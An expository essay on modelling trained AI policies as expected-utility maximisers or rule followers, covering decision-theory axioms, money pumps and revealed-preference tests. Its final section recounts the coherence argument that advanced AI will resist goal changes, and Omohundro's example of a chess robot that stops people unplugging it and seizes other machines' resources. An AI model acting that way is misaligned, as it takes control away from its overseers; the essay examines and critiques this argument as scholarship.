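# Expected-Utility Maximisation and Adaptive Rule-Following as Models of Trained AI Policies

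## Two models of choice and what a trained policy is

In artificial intelligence, a policy is the mapping from what a system observes to what it does. A chess program's policy turns a board position into a move, and a language model's policy turns text into probabilities for the next word. Engineers usually create a policy by training a neural network, adjusting its internal numbers (its weights) until its outputs score well. The policy is whatever mapping those weights compute. Nobody can read the weights as a list of instructions, so predicting how the system will act in an unfamiliar situation requires a model of the policy, which is a simpler description to reason with.

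Decision theory and economics supply two models of choice. An expected-utility maximiser has beliefs about what each action leads to and a measure of how good each result is, and it uses these to work out the best action. An adaptive rule follower repeats whatever earned reward in similar situations in the past, until new feedback changes its habits. Both models can fit everything a policy does in training and still predict different behaviour once the environment changes. This difference matters in practice because developers routinely train a system in one set of conditions and use it in another.

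### Policies, rewards and training

The two models are easiest to compare in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by acting. At each step the environment is in some state s, the system takes an action a, and the environment moves to a new state s′ and returns a reward r, a number that the designers attach to what happened. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, write the policy as π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s. They measure its value by the reward it can expect to collect from a state onward:

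V(s) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 on the first step, 0.9 on the second and 0.81 on the third. Training searches for a policy with a high value. But reward is part of the training procedure, and these definitions don't imply that the trained network represents reward or aims at it.

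The training distribution is the set of situations that occurred during a system's training and how often each occurred. For a robot trained by day in one building, it includes thousands of views of the corridors in good light and none in the dark.

Developers often freeze a model's weights before use, but a frozen policy can still adapt to some extent. As Schulz and Scheuber (2026) explain in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, a language model's reply depends on its weights, a random draw and its context, which is the text in front of it, including any record of its own earlier actions. Further training changes the weights, whereas a new conversation clears only the context. A frozen model can therefore change its behaviour partway through a task because an earlier attempt failed, then lose that change when the next task begins in a new conversation.

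### Expected utility

The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability given that action:

EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) · u(o)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. With the umbrella, the walker stays dry but is encumbered, which has a utility of 5 whatever the weather. Without it, the walker gets wet if it rains (utility 0) and stays dry and unencumbered if it doesn't (utility 10).

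EU(take) = 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5

EU(leave) = 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

The walker should take the umbrella. If the three outcomes instead had utilities of 4, 2 and 8, their order would be the same, but leaving the umbrella would score 4.4 and taking it would score 4, so the walker should leave it. Utilities must therefore measure how much better one outcome is than another, and an agent's preferences yield such numbers only if those preferences satisfy certain axioms.

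The formula separates beliefs, P, from the goal, u. If the forecast improves and the chance of rain drops to 0.4, leaving the umbrella scores 6 on the original utilities and taking it still scores 5. A maximiser switches to leaving it at once, without first having to get wet or be retrained, because its goal is the same and only the probability of rain has changed.

### Decision rules and learning rules

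A walker might instead take an umbrella every day in November, without working out the best act each time. This is a decision rule, a fixed way of acting in a class of situations. The walker may have adopted it after several wet Novembers. A learning rule is the procedure by which experience revises a decision rule.

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, shows the two side by side. The system stores a number Q(s, a) for each action in each state, an estimate of the reward that will follow. After each step it corrects the estimate:

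Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here η is the learning rate, and the maximum is the best stored number in the new state. Suppose a robot at a junction has stored 2.0 for turning left. It turns left, receives no immediate reward, and reaches a spot where the best stored number is 5. With γ = 0.9 and η = 0.1, the bracket comes to 0 + 4.5 − 2.0 = 2.5, and the stored number for turning left rises to 2.25. This update is the learning rule. The decision rule is to take the action with the largest stored number, and the robot keeps following it after engineers switch off the updates.

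Choosing the action with the largest Q value looks a lot like maximising expected utility. But each Q value combines what used to follow from an action with what those results used to be worth, so the system has no separate P or u to revise when one of them changes. Carvalho and colleagues call such a system model-free. A model-based system stores the rewards and a world model, which represents what follows from each action in each state, and computes its choice from these when it has to act. It can respond more flexibly, but it needs more computation.

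Acting from habit can be compatible with maximising expected utility. Wolfgang Schwarz points out in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* that the theory specifies which acts to choose without specifying the inner process that produces the choice. Someone who brushes their teeth every morning without thinking may be maximising expected utility with very little mental effort. A well-trained rule can therefore pass every test for a maximiser, at least in the conditions it was trained in.

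### One robot, three policies

A delivery robot might be trained in a single building. Every trip starts at the loading bay with the battery low, and the robot earns a reward of 1 when it reaches the charger, which is always beside the building's only blue door. By the end of training, the robot drives straight to the charger. At least three policies would produce this behaviour.

- The charge maximiser assigns utility 1 to charging and 0 to everything else, and picks the action most likely to lead to a charge.
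- The door maximiser assigns utility 1 to being at the blue door and is otherwise the same.
- The route follower has no utilities. It has learned to leave the bay, take the second left and stop at the end of the corridor.

Suppose the corridor gets the robot to its destination with probability 0.95 and a detour through the canteen does so with probability 0.7. For the charge maximiser, the expected utilities of the two routes are 0.95 and 0.7. The charger and the door stand together, so any action is as likely to lead to one as to the other, and the door maximiser's expected utilities are the same. The route follower takes the corridor without computing anything. All three act alike in every training situation and collect the same reward, so no training score can distinguish them.

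These three are a small selection of the possibilities. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) makes this point with the example of a mouse that runs towards cheese in a maze. The mouse's goal could be this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger, and its run is consistent with all of these. The robot's goal could likewise be this charger, any charger, or a charger with something blue next to it.

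### What behaviour shows about mechanism

"The robot maximises charge" can be read in two ways. As an as-if description, it means that the robot chooses as a charge maximiser would. As a claim about mechanism, it means that something inside the robot represents charging and outcomes and selects actions by comparing them. Decision theorists have long been divided between these readings. *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (Okasha, 2015) observes that philosophers typically take beliefs and utilities to be psychologically real, while economists typically treat them as only representations of preferences. An as-if description can be useful even when the mechanism is plainly different. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold makes food scarce. This description helps people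 anticipate what bears will do as the climate changes.

An as-if description is based on a policy's choices, and researchers can measure how well it fits them. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) scores a policy by how well the hypothesis that it optimises a given utility function predicts its actions. The comparison covers optimisers at every level of competence, so a clumsy agent can still count as goal-directed. Oddly, a policy that minimises the utility can score just as high as one that maximises it. In the robot's building, the charge and door hypotheses would get identical scores, and the route follower would score the same as the two maximisers.

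Claims about mechanism need evidence from inside the system. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) notes that when a robot's gripper closes short of a bowl, an observer sees what went wrong but not why. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined both behaviour and internal representations in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, move through a grid to a goal square one step at a time. In one layout, the grid contained a key but no door to open. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. This could reflect a second goal, a rule about keys left over from training, or simple error, and an observer cannot tell which from the moves alone.

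Arghal and colleagues then trained probes, small classifiers that predict a fact from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a coarse map of the grid, the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and plans several moves long. This is better evidence of planning than the route alone, but a probe shows only that the information is present, and the network might not use it. *General agents contain world models* (2025) describes a stronger method, which is to alter the internal representation and check whether the policy behaves as if the world had changed.

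Behaviour tells us more about mechanism when experimenters change the conditions. *Navigation through the complex world* (2023) reviews one such test, outcome devaluation, in which researchers train an animal to act for food, then devalue the food by pairing it with an unpleasant injection. The animal typically loses its motivation to get the food, which suggests that the outcome's value was driving the action. Extensively trained animals often keep acting for the food, which suggests a habit. When researchers disrupted the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region that supports habits, actions remained sensitive to devaluation. This result links the behavioural difference to a mechanism, which the behavioural test alone could not do.

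### How an environment can change

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations of training and those of use. It covers several quite different events, which Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, separate by splitting one step of interaction into its parts:

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

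The symbol o stands for the observation, which may differ from the true state. Four of the five factors describe the robot's surroundings, sensors and task.

| What changes | Factor | Example in the robot's building |
|---|---|---|
| How often states occur | p(s) | Trips start in the canteen instead of the loading bay |
| What actions cause | p(s′ given s, a) | Someone locks a gate across the corridor |
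| What outcomes are worth | p(r given s, a, s′) | The owner now rewards delivered parcels and no longer rewards charging |
| What is observed | p(o given s) | A camera fault turns blue into grey |

The remaining factor, p(a | s, o), is the policy. It can also shift, for instance when running the same weights at lower numerical precision changes the actions, but that is a change in the system rather than in its environment.

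Which row an event belongs in can depend on how the state is described. Suppose the owner moves the charger away from the blue door. If the state includes the building's layout, every trip now has a layout that never occurred in training. If the state records only the robot's position, the move changes what actions cause, because driving to the door no longer leads to a charge.

Some shifts are invisible at first. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent initially starts on the left 70% of the time, with a camera that works correctly. Later it starts on the left only 30% of the time, and the camera is mirrored. The picture shows "left" 70% of the time in both periods, so nothing looks different until the agent moves and its movements come out reversed. No learning method did best under every kind of shift in the benchmarks and grid-world experiments Wibowo and colleagues examined.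 A report that a policy is robust is therefore of little use unless it specifies the change the policy withstood.

Even complete knowledge of an agent's goal may not be enough to predict its response to a shift. Bellot and colleagues construct a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B, to maximise an average outcome Y. They give two world models the AI might have, both of which fit everything observable in training, where A averages 0.4 and B averages 0.6. The patients then start taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a set level. Under one world model, A now averages 0.2 and B averages 0.8, while under the other, A averages 0.8 and B averages 0.4. An observer who is certain that the AI maximises Y still cannot tell which treatment it will pick.

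In the expected-utility model, the utility function u stays fixed when the environment changes. The agent updates its probabilities P as far as it can detect the change, then derives a new action from u and P. In the rule-following model, the link from situation to action stays fixed until feedback revises it, and no feedback reaches the weights of a frozen policy. Predicting what a trained policy will do in a changed environment therefore requires knowing whether its goal or its rule stays fixed.

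## Expected utility and the consistency it requires

Treating a policy as an expected-utility maximiser assumes that its choices are consistent enough for some utility function to account for them. Decision theorists make this condition precise with representation theorems, which show that choices satisfy certain axioms if and only if some utility function, with probabilities where needed, accounts for them. The axioms restrict how an agent's choices relate to one another, but not what the agent wants, so a robot that seeks the blue door can satisfy them as fully as one that seeks the charger.

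### The four axioms

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known representation theorem in 1944. It concerns lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have known probabilities. The lottery pA + (1 − p)B yields A with probability p and B otherwise. A ≽ B means the agent finds A at least as good as B, A ≻ B means it strictly prefers A, and A ~ B means it is indifferent.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
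|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent can compare any two options | A ≽ B or B ≽ A |
| Transitivity | Preferences never run in a circle | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C |
| Continuity | Some lottery over a better and a worse option is exactly as good as an option in between | If A ≽ B ≽ C, then B ~ pA + (1 − p)C for some p from 0 to 1 |
| Independence | Mixing the same third option into both sides leaves a preference unchanged | For 0 < p ≤ 1, A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C |

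The options can themselves be lotteries. The theorem also assumes that the agent cares only about the overall probability of each outcome, so a lottery over lotteries is as good as a single lottery with the same overall probabilities.

The strength of the completeness requirement depends on what a preference is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that completeness holds automatically for economists who equate preference with choice, because an agent facing two options must do something. A trained policy is complete in this sense, since it returns some output for every input. But if a preference is a considered judgement, an agent may have no such judgement between, say, teaching two more people to read and helping two more people live to sixty.

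Continuity implies that no outcome is so bad that an agent would refuse every gamble containing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that many people who think they would accept no risk of death for $10 would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if there is a utility function u for which

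A ≽ B exactly when EU(A) ≥ EU(B).

The proof uses probabilities to measure utility. It assigns the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. For any other outcome, continuity guarantees a lottery between the best and worst outcomes that the agent finds equally good, and the chance of the best outcome in that lottery is the outcome's utility. Independence then lets the proof replace each outcome in any lottery with its equivalent lottery. This leaves only a chance of the best outcome and a chance of the worst, and the chance of the best equals the original lottery's expected utility. Since the agent prefers a higher chance of the best outcome, it ranks lotteries by expected utility.

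The encyclopedia's example is a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. The traveller is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have 3/4. If Amsterdam has 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok must have 4. The two scales are related by u′ = 4u + 1, and in general any two utility functions for the same preferences satisfy

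u′ = au + b, with a > 0.

Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way, since they differ only in their unit and zero point. Changing the unit and zero point of a utility scale never alters a decision. Doubling the umbrella utilities from the previous section and adding 1 turns the expected utilities of 5 and 4 into 11 and 9, and the walker still takes the umbrella. The size of a utility therefore means nothing on its own. If one robot has a utility of 10 for charging and another has a utility of 1, this doesn't show that the first has a stronger preference for charging.

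### When nobody supplies the probabilities

A delivery robot choosing between the corridor and the canteen may have no figure for the chance that either is clear. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem covers such cases by deriving both the agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences.

Savage distinguished states of the world, which the agent cannot control, from outcomes, which it cares about. An act assigns an outcome to every state. Driving down the corridor, for instance, leads to a charge if the corridor is clear and to a flat battery if it isn't. Savage placed six axioms on preferences over acts:

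- Preferences are complete and transitive.
- When two acts have the same outcome in some states, those states make no difference to which act the agent prefers. This is the sure-thing principle, the counterpart of independence.
- The ranking of outcomes does not depend on the state in which they occur.
- The size of a prize does not affect which event the agent would rather stake it on.
- The agent is not indifferent between all acts.
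- States divide finely enough that changing an act's outcome in a sufficiently unlikely event never reverses a strict preference.

If an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms, it maximises expected utility for exactly one probability function P and a utility function u that is unique up to the choice of unit and zero. P comes from the agent's choices about which event a prize should depend on. If the robot would rather get a reward when the corridor is clear than the same reward when the canteen is clear, it treats a clear corridor as more likely than a clear canteen.

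Some common choices are inconsistent with any assignment of probabilities. In Daniel Ellsberg's puzzle, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 balls that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet $100 on red than on black, and on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference requires P(red) > P(black). The second requires P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), and therefore P(black) > P(red). These people prefer known risks to unknown ones, an attitude called ambiguity aversion, which Savage's axioms exclude.

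The theorem also requires preferences that no real agent has, because the agent must rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states. If one outcome is "I drink lemonade in hot weather", the agent must rank an act that produces this outcome when the weather is cold. Describing the outcome as "I drink lemonade" removes the contradiction, but lemonade is then worth more in some states than in others, which violates Savage's third axiom. Richard Jeffrey's later theory avoids these impossible acts, but its result is weaker because the same preferences can fit two probability functions that disagree about which of two events is more likely.

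Even if P and u are unique, the agent may only behave as if it had the beliefs and desires they describe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* concede this but favour treating the functions as the agent's real beliefs and desires, because that best explains its preferences.

### Breaking transitivity: a money pump

An agent that strictly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no utility function, because u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A) is impossible. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with a sure loss. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, tells the story of a new professor in 1955 and a dean with three contracts:

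- A is a full professorship at $5,000.
- B is an associate professorship at $5,500.
- C is an assistant professorship at $6,000.

The professor prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the first contract offers more prestige for only slightly less pay. But C pays so much more than A that the professor prefers C to A. The professor starts with A and pays the dean $20 to exchange it for C, then $20 more to exchange C for B and $20 more to exchange B for A. The professor now holds the original contract and is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

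A professor who knew the whole sequence in advance could avoid paying. Suppose the dean charges only for the last exchange. The professor can foresee that taking B would lead to paying for A, and prefers keeping C to paying for A, so the professor takes C and declines B.

Gustafsson therefore rearranges the offers so that foresight doesn't help. The professor holds A, and the dean makes up to three offers, stopping when the professor accepts one. The dean offers to end the matter at once for a $20 fee, leaving the professor with A. If the professor refuses, the dean offers B for A, and after another refusal, C for A. A professor with foresight works backwards:

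1. At the last offer, the professor would take C, because C is better than A.
2. At the offer before it, refusing leads to C, so the choice is between B and C. The professor would take B.
3. At the opening offer, refusing leads to B, so the choice is between B and A less $20. The professor prefers A by more than $20, and pays.

The professor could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers. The argument assumes that the professor's preferences stay the same throughout, and that at each step the professor considers only the options still available. An agent that could stick to a plan would violate the second assumption. Whether capable AI must satisfy the axioms to avoid such losses therefore depends partly on whether these assumptions hold for it.

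### Breaking independence: the Allais choices

Maurice Allais devised the most famous challenge to independence in the early 1950s. In the encyclopedia's version, someone chooses a lottery and then draws one of 100 numbered tickets. The lottery and the ticket together determine the prize.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
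| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1, because L2 guarantees $2,400, and prefer L3 to L4, because both might pay nothing and L3 has the larger prize. No utility function allows both preferences. If L2 has the higher expected utility, then

u(2400) > 0.01u(0) + 0.33u(2500) + 0.66u(2400),

and subtracting 0.66u(2400) from both sides gives

0.34u(2400) > 0.01u(0) + 0.33u(2500).

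If L3 has a higher expected utility than L4, then

0.67u(0) + 0.33u(2500) > 0.34u(2400) + 0.66u(0),

and subtracting 0.66u(0) gives

0.01u(0) + 0.33u(2500) > 0.34u(2400).

The two results contradict each other, whatever the person's attitude to money. The terms that cancel come from tickets 35–100, on which both lotteries in each pair pay the same amount. Without those tickets, both decisions are between a sure $2,400 and a 33-in-34 chance of $2,500, so independence requires the same choice in both.

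Gustafsson constructs a money pump for violations of independence too. Applied to these tickets, it exploits someone who holds L3, prefers L3 to L4, and would take a sure $2,400 over a 33-in-34 chance of $2,500. The draw happens in two stages. The first reveals only whether the number drawn is between 1 and 34. If it is, a dealer offers a sure $2,400 in exchange for the remaining gamble, and the person accepts. But holding L3 and accepting this exchange amounts to holding L4. A person who foresees this will pay a small fee at the start for a version of L3 with no exchange on offer, even though they could have kept L3 for free by declining the exchange.

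One defence of the Allais choices is that winning nothing feels worse after giving up a certain $2,400, so the $0 in L1 is a different outcome from the $0 in L3. This description makes the two preferences consistent. But a sufficiently fine description can make any choices consistent, so Gustafsson counts two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Anyone testing an AI system faces the same problem, because whether the system violated an axiom depends partly on how the tester described its options.

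### Why real systems need a different kind of test

Observed choices can prove that an agent violates the axioms, as a single cycle of strict preferences does, but they can't prove that it satisfies them. Even three outcomes yield infinitely many lotteries. In Savage's framework, 10 states and 5 outcomes give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 acts and about 48 trillion pairs to compare. Some axioms, such as continuity, can't be refuted by any finite list of choices. Continuity requires only that a suitable probability exists, and that probability might be one nobody has tried.

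Offering an agent a choice can also change its expected utilities, so its answer may not reflect the ones it had before. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* notes that the offer gives the agent new information, including the fact that it faces the choice.

Economists therefore ask only whether some maximiser could have made all the recorded choices. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) collects three tests of this and proposes using them on language models, which can easily answer thousands of invented problems. Each test checks the responses only against one another, so it needs no correct answers.

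### Testing stated probabilities

Bruno de Finetti's test applies to an agent that states a probability for each of several events. The tester treats each probability as a price at which the agent will buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. De Finetti proved that the stated numbers fit some probability function if and only if no combination of bets at these prices guarantees the agent a loss.

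Suppose a forecaster gives both rain and no rain a probability of 0.6. Someone sells the forecaster two tickets for a total of 1.2, one that pays 1 if it rains and one that pays 1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the forecaster loses 0.2 whatever the weather. To compare failures of different sizes, Andrews measures the largest guaranteed loss per unit of total stake. The total stake here is 2, so the measure is 0.1. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, computes this number for any finite collection of events.

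De Finetti's test checks whether a forecaster's probabilities contradict each other. A forecaster who gives rain in the Sahara a probability of 0.9 and no rain a probability of 0.1 passes, because they sum to 1. Only a comparison with actual weather can show that the forecast is bad.

### Testing purchases

Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem applies to an agent that repeatedly spends a budget at different prices. On occasion t, prices are pₜ and the agent buys bundle xₜ, so it spends pₜ · xₜ, the sum of each price times the quantity bought. If another bundle xₛ would have cost no more at those prices, the agent has revealed that it finds xₜ at least as good as xₛ, and such comparisons can form chains.

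Under the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP), if the agent has revealed, directly or through a chain, that xₜ is at least as good as xₛ, then xₜ must not have cost strictly less than xₛ when the agent bought xₛ. Otherwise the agent could have had something at least as good and kept some money. Afriat's theorem implies that a record of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous utility function that increases with quantity accounts for every purchase.

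Suppose an agent makes two purchases of two goods:

| Prices | Bundle bought | Cost | Cost of the other bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (2, 0) | 4 | 2 |
| (1, 2) | (0, 2) | 4 | 2 |

Each time, the agent spends its whole budget on the more expensive good, although the other bundle costs half as much. The first purchase therefore reveals that the agent prefers (2, 0) to (0, 2), and the second reveals the opposite. This violates GARP, so no utility function that increases with quantity can explain both purchases.

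In principle, a trader could exploit this agent by buying (2, 0) at the second prices and selling it to the agent at the first, then buying (0, 2) at the first prices and selling it to the agent at the second. Each bundle costs the trader 2 and sells for 4, so the trader makes a total profit of 4 on sales of 8.

GARP either holds or fails, so economists often measure the size of a failure with Afriat's critical cost efficiency index. To compute it, they multiply every budget by a factor e between 0 and 1 before checking which bundles the agent could have afforded. Here the other bundle counts as affordable only if 2 ≤ 4e, so both comparisons disappear once e falls below 0.5. The index is the highest e up to which the record avoids a contradiction, which here is 0.5. A consistent record scores 1.

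Ties can also produce a score of 1 when GARP fails, because a bundle that costs exactly the whole budget is no longer affordable if the budget shrinks even slightly. Andrews shows that drawing the prices at random avoids this with probability one if the agent spends its whole budget and responds to each problem separately.

### Testing beliefs and goals together

An agent could state coherent probabilities and have consistent tastes without combining the two in its decisions. In *Savage in the Market*, Echenique and Saito (2015) devised a test of whether an agent combines them. The agent spends a budget on claims that each pay 1 in one state of the world, such as rain. It passes if one set of probabilities and one utility function for money could explain all its purchases. The test assumes that the agent is risk-averse, so each extra unit of money is worth no more to it than the one before.

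The following agent passes Afriat's test and fails this one.

| Purchase | Price of rain claim | Price of dry claim | Rain claims bought | Dry claims bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The agent paid 17 for the first bundle when the second would have cost 4, which reveals a preference for the first, larger bundle. It paid 5 for the second bundle when the first would have cost 16, more than it could afford, so this purchase doesn't reveal the opposite preference. The two purchases therefore satisfy GARP, and some utility function over pairs of claims accounts for both.

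Expected utility imposes a further condition. A maximiser buys claims on each state until the last unit of money spent on rain is worth as much as the last unit spent on dry weather. If u′(x) is the value of a little more money to an agent that already has x, the two purchases imply

P(rain)/P(dry) = 2 × u′(5)/u′(6) ≥ 2

P(rain)/P(dry) = ½ × u′(2)/u′(1) ≤ ½.

The inequalities follow from risk aversion, which makes u′(5) at least as large as u′(6) and u′(2) no larger than u′(1). The first purchase requires a belief that rain is at least twice as likely as dry weather, and the second requires a belief that rain is at most half as likely, so no single belief is consistent with both purchases.

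Echenique and Saito's general axiom extends this reasoning to any number of states and purchases. The tester lists pairs of payoffs, with the larger payoff on the left, so that each state and each purchase appears equally often on the left and on the right. The unknown probabilities and the unknown value of a larger budget then cancel out. For each pair, the tester divides the claim price for the left-hand payoff by the claim price for the right-hand one, then multiplies these ratios together. The axiom requires that the product not exceed 1 for any such list. In the example, the pairs are (6, 5) and (2, 1), and the product is 2 × 2 = 4, which violates the axiom. Echenique and Saito proved that a record satisfies the axiom if and only if a risk-averse expected-utility maximiser could have produced it, and they give an efficient way to check.

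Andrews adds a graded score that ignores a comparison when the two payoffs are close enough. The contradiction above disappears once the score ignores the comparison between 6 and 5, so the record scores 5/6.

An agent can fail this test and still be coherent in some sense. Someone for whom extra money loses its value faster on dry days than on wet ones could have made both purchases. People often fail in this way. Echenique, Imai and Saito, in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, found that most of their subjects' choices were consistent with maximising some utility function. The subjects also responded to price changes in the direction expected utility predicts, but too weakly to fit the theory.

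### What a pass leaves open

Each of these tests is exact for the recorded choices. If an agent passes, at least one objective of the kind being tested accounts for all of those choices, so no further test of the same data can reject that kind of rationality. Andrews stresses that this objective could still be a terrible one.

Passing Afriat's test also does not show that the agent maximises anything internally. Consider a shopping program that always spends half its budget on each of two goods. It stores no utilities and compares no bundles, yet it passes the test at all possible prices because its purchases maximise the product of the two quantities. A program that always spends everything on the more expensive good is equally simple but fails, as in the worked case. Simple decision rules can therefore be consistent or inconsistent, and Afriat's test cannot distinguish a consistent rule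 from a maximiser.

Many utility functions also fit any record of choices that passes the test. Suppose an agent buys (0, 4) at prices (2, 1) and (4, 0) at prices (1, 2), spending everything on the cheaper good both times. If x and y are the quantities of the two goods, the utility functions x + y and x + 1.2y both fit these choices exactly. At prices (10, 11), however, an agent maximising x + y buys only the first good, while one maximising x + 1.2y buys only the second. More choices would rule out some candidates, but only choices at relative prices close to these would distinguish these two.

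The agent may not remain consistent when it faces new prices. Suppose the prices change to (5, 1), further apart than any it has faced, and it buys (1, 0) for 5. The bundle (0, 4) would have cost 4, so this choice reveals that the agent prefers (1, 0) to (0, 4). But at prices (2, 1) it paid 4 for (0, 4) when (1, 0) would have cost only 2. With the new choice added, the agent's record violates GARP, and the efficiency index falls from 1 to 0.8. Similarly, a policy can pass every test on choices from its training distribution even if no single utility function fits both those choices and the ones it makes elsewhere.

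## Does avoiding exploitation make an AI an expected-utility maximiser?

Tests of recorded choices cannot show that a policy will stay consistent in conditions it has never met. Some AI safety researchers have argued that a sufficiently capable AI would be consistent everywhere, because inconsistency costs it things it values. The argument goes back to *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008), and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, developed it in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). In outline:

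1. An agent that does not act as an expected-utility maximiser can be exploited, meaning that some series of choices would leave it with a sure loss by its own standards.
2. Advanced AI will not be exploitable.
3. Advanced AI will therefore act as an expected-utility maximiser.
4. Such a maximiser will have goals of its own, and will protect itself, gather resources and resist changes to those goals.

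Omohundro (2009) illustrated the last step in *AGI-08 Talk* with a robot built only to play chess. The robot wins no games while it is switched off, so it would try to stop people from unplugging it. It would also try to break into other machines and take their resources, because more resources help with almost any goal.

### Can every other agent be exploited?

Money pumps for cyclic preferences and for the Allais choices suggest that inconsistent agents can be made to lose money whatever happens. But in 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that no theorem extends this to every agent that fails to maximise expected utility. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage connect axioms to utility functions and do not involve losses. De Finetti's theorem does involve sure losses, but it restricts only an agent's probabilities.

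Yudkowsky relied on a different result, Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. A policy is dominated if some other policy does at least as well in every circumstance and better in at least one. Wald's theorem shows, roughly, that an undominated policy maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it can't show that an agent needs complete preferences to avoid losses. Yudkowsky acknowledged in a footnote that his demonstrations were intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist.

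The theorems leave out agents with incomplete preferences. Suppose a robot delivers parcels and cleans rooms. It prefers one day's work to another only if the first is better on one task and no worse on the other.

| Day's work | Parcels delivered | Rooms cleaned |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 |
| A− | 9 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 8 |

The robot prefers A to A−, but has no preference between A and B or between A− and B. This lack of preference isn't indifference, because if the robot were indifferent between A− and B, the extra parcel in A would make it prefer A to B.

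The robot is due to do A. Its manager offers to exchange A for B, and then B for A−. Neither exchange goes against the robot's preferences, so it might accept both and end up with A−, one parcel worse off. Thornley's remedy is a history-dependent rule that forbids the robot from accepting an option worse than one it has already given up. The robot can still exchange A for B, but it then refuses A−, because A− is worse than A. It ends up with B, which it doesn't consider worse than A.

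No utility function over a day's work is consistent with this robot's choices. Exchanging A for B requires u(B) ≥ u(A), and preferring A to A− requires u(A) > u(A−), so u(B) > u(A−). But if the robot had started with B and had never been able to choose A, it might have exchanged B for A−, which requires u(A−) ≥ u(B).

Thornley also showed that the rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose an agent has given up A and must now choose between X and Y. It prefers X to Y, but the rule forbids X because X is worse than A. By transitivity, Y is worse than A too. An agent that foresaw this would not have given up A for a choice between X and Y.

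The rule depends only on the past, so the robot must also plan. Suppose the manager will offer to exchange A for B, and then B for 11 parcels and 5 rooms. A robot that refuses the first exchange because B is no better than A never gets the extra parcel. The robot can avoid both kinds of loss by choosing a sequence of exchanges whose result no other available sequence beats, and then sticking to it.

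Sticking to a plan also blocks the money pump for independence. Someone who holds L3 in the Allais example can decide in advance to decline the sure $2,400, and so keep L3 without paying a fee. The decision theorist Scott Garrabrant has objected that arguments for independence assume agents stop caring about how they would have fared under other outcomes once they learn the result of a draw. An agent that keeps caring about those outcomes can violate independence without a sure loss.

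### Replies to the incomplete robot

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied to Thornley that a narrower theorem still holds: an agent must act as an expected-utility maximiser if it has complete preferences and avoids dominated strategies. Thornley accepted this, so the remaining question is whether advanced AI will have complete preferences.

Gustafsson's money pump forces a loss on agents with incomplete preferences, but it assumes that a rational agent considers only the options it can still reach. Thornley's rule violates this assumption. Even if Gustafsson is right about rationality, we need evidence that an AI will ignore its history before we can predict that it will lose, and the robot has a good reason to take its history into account.

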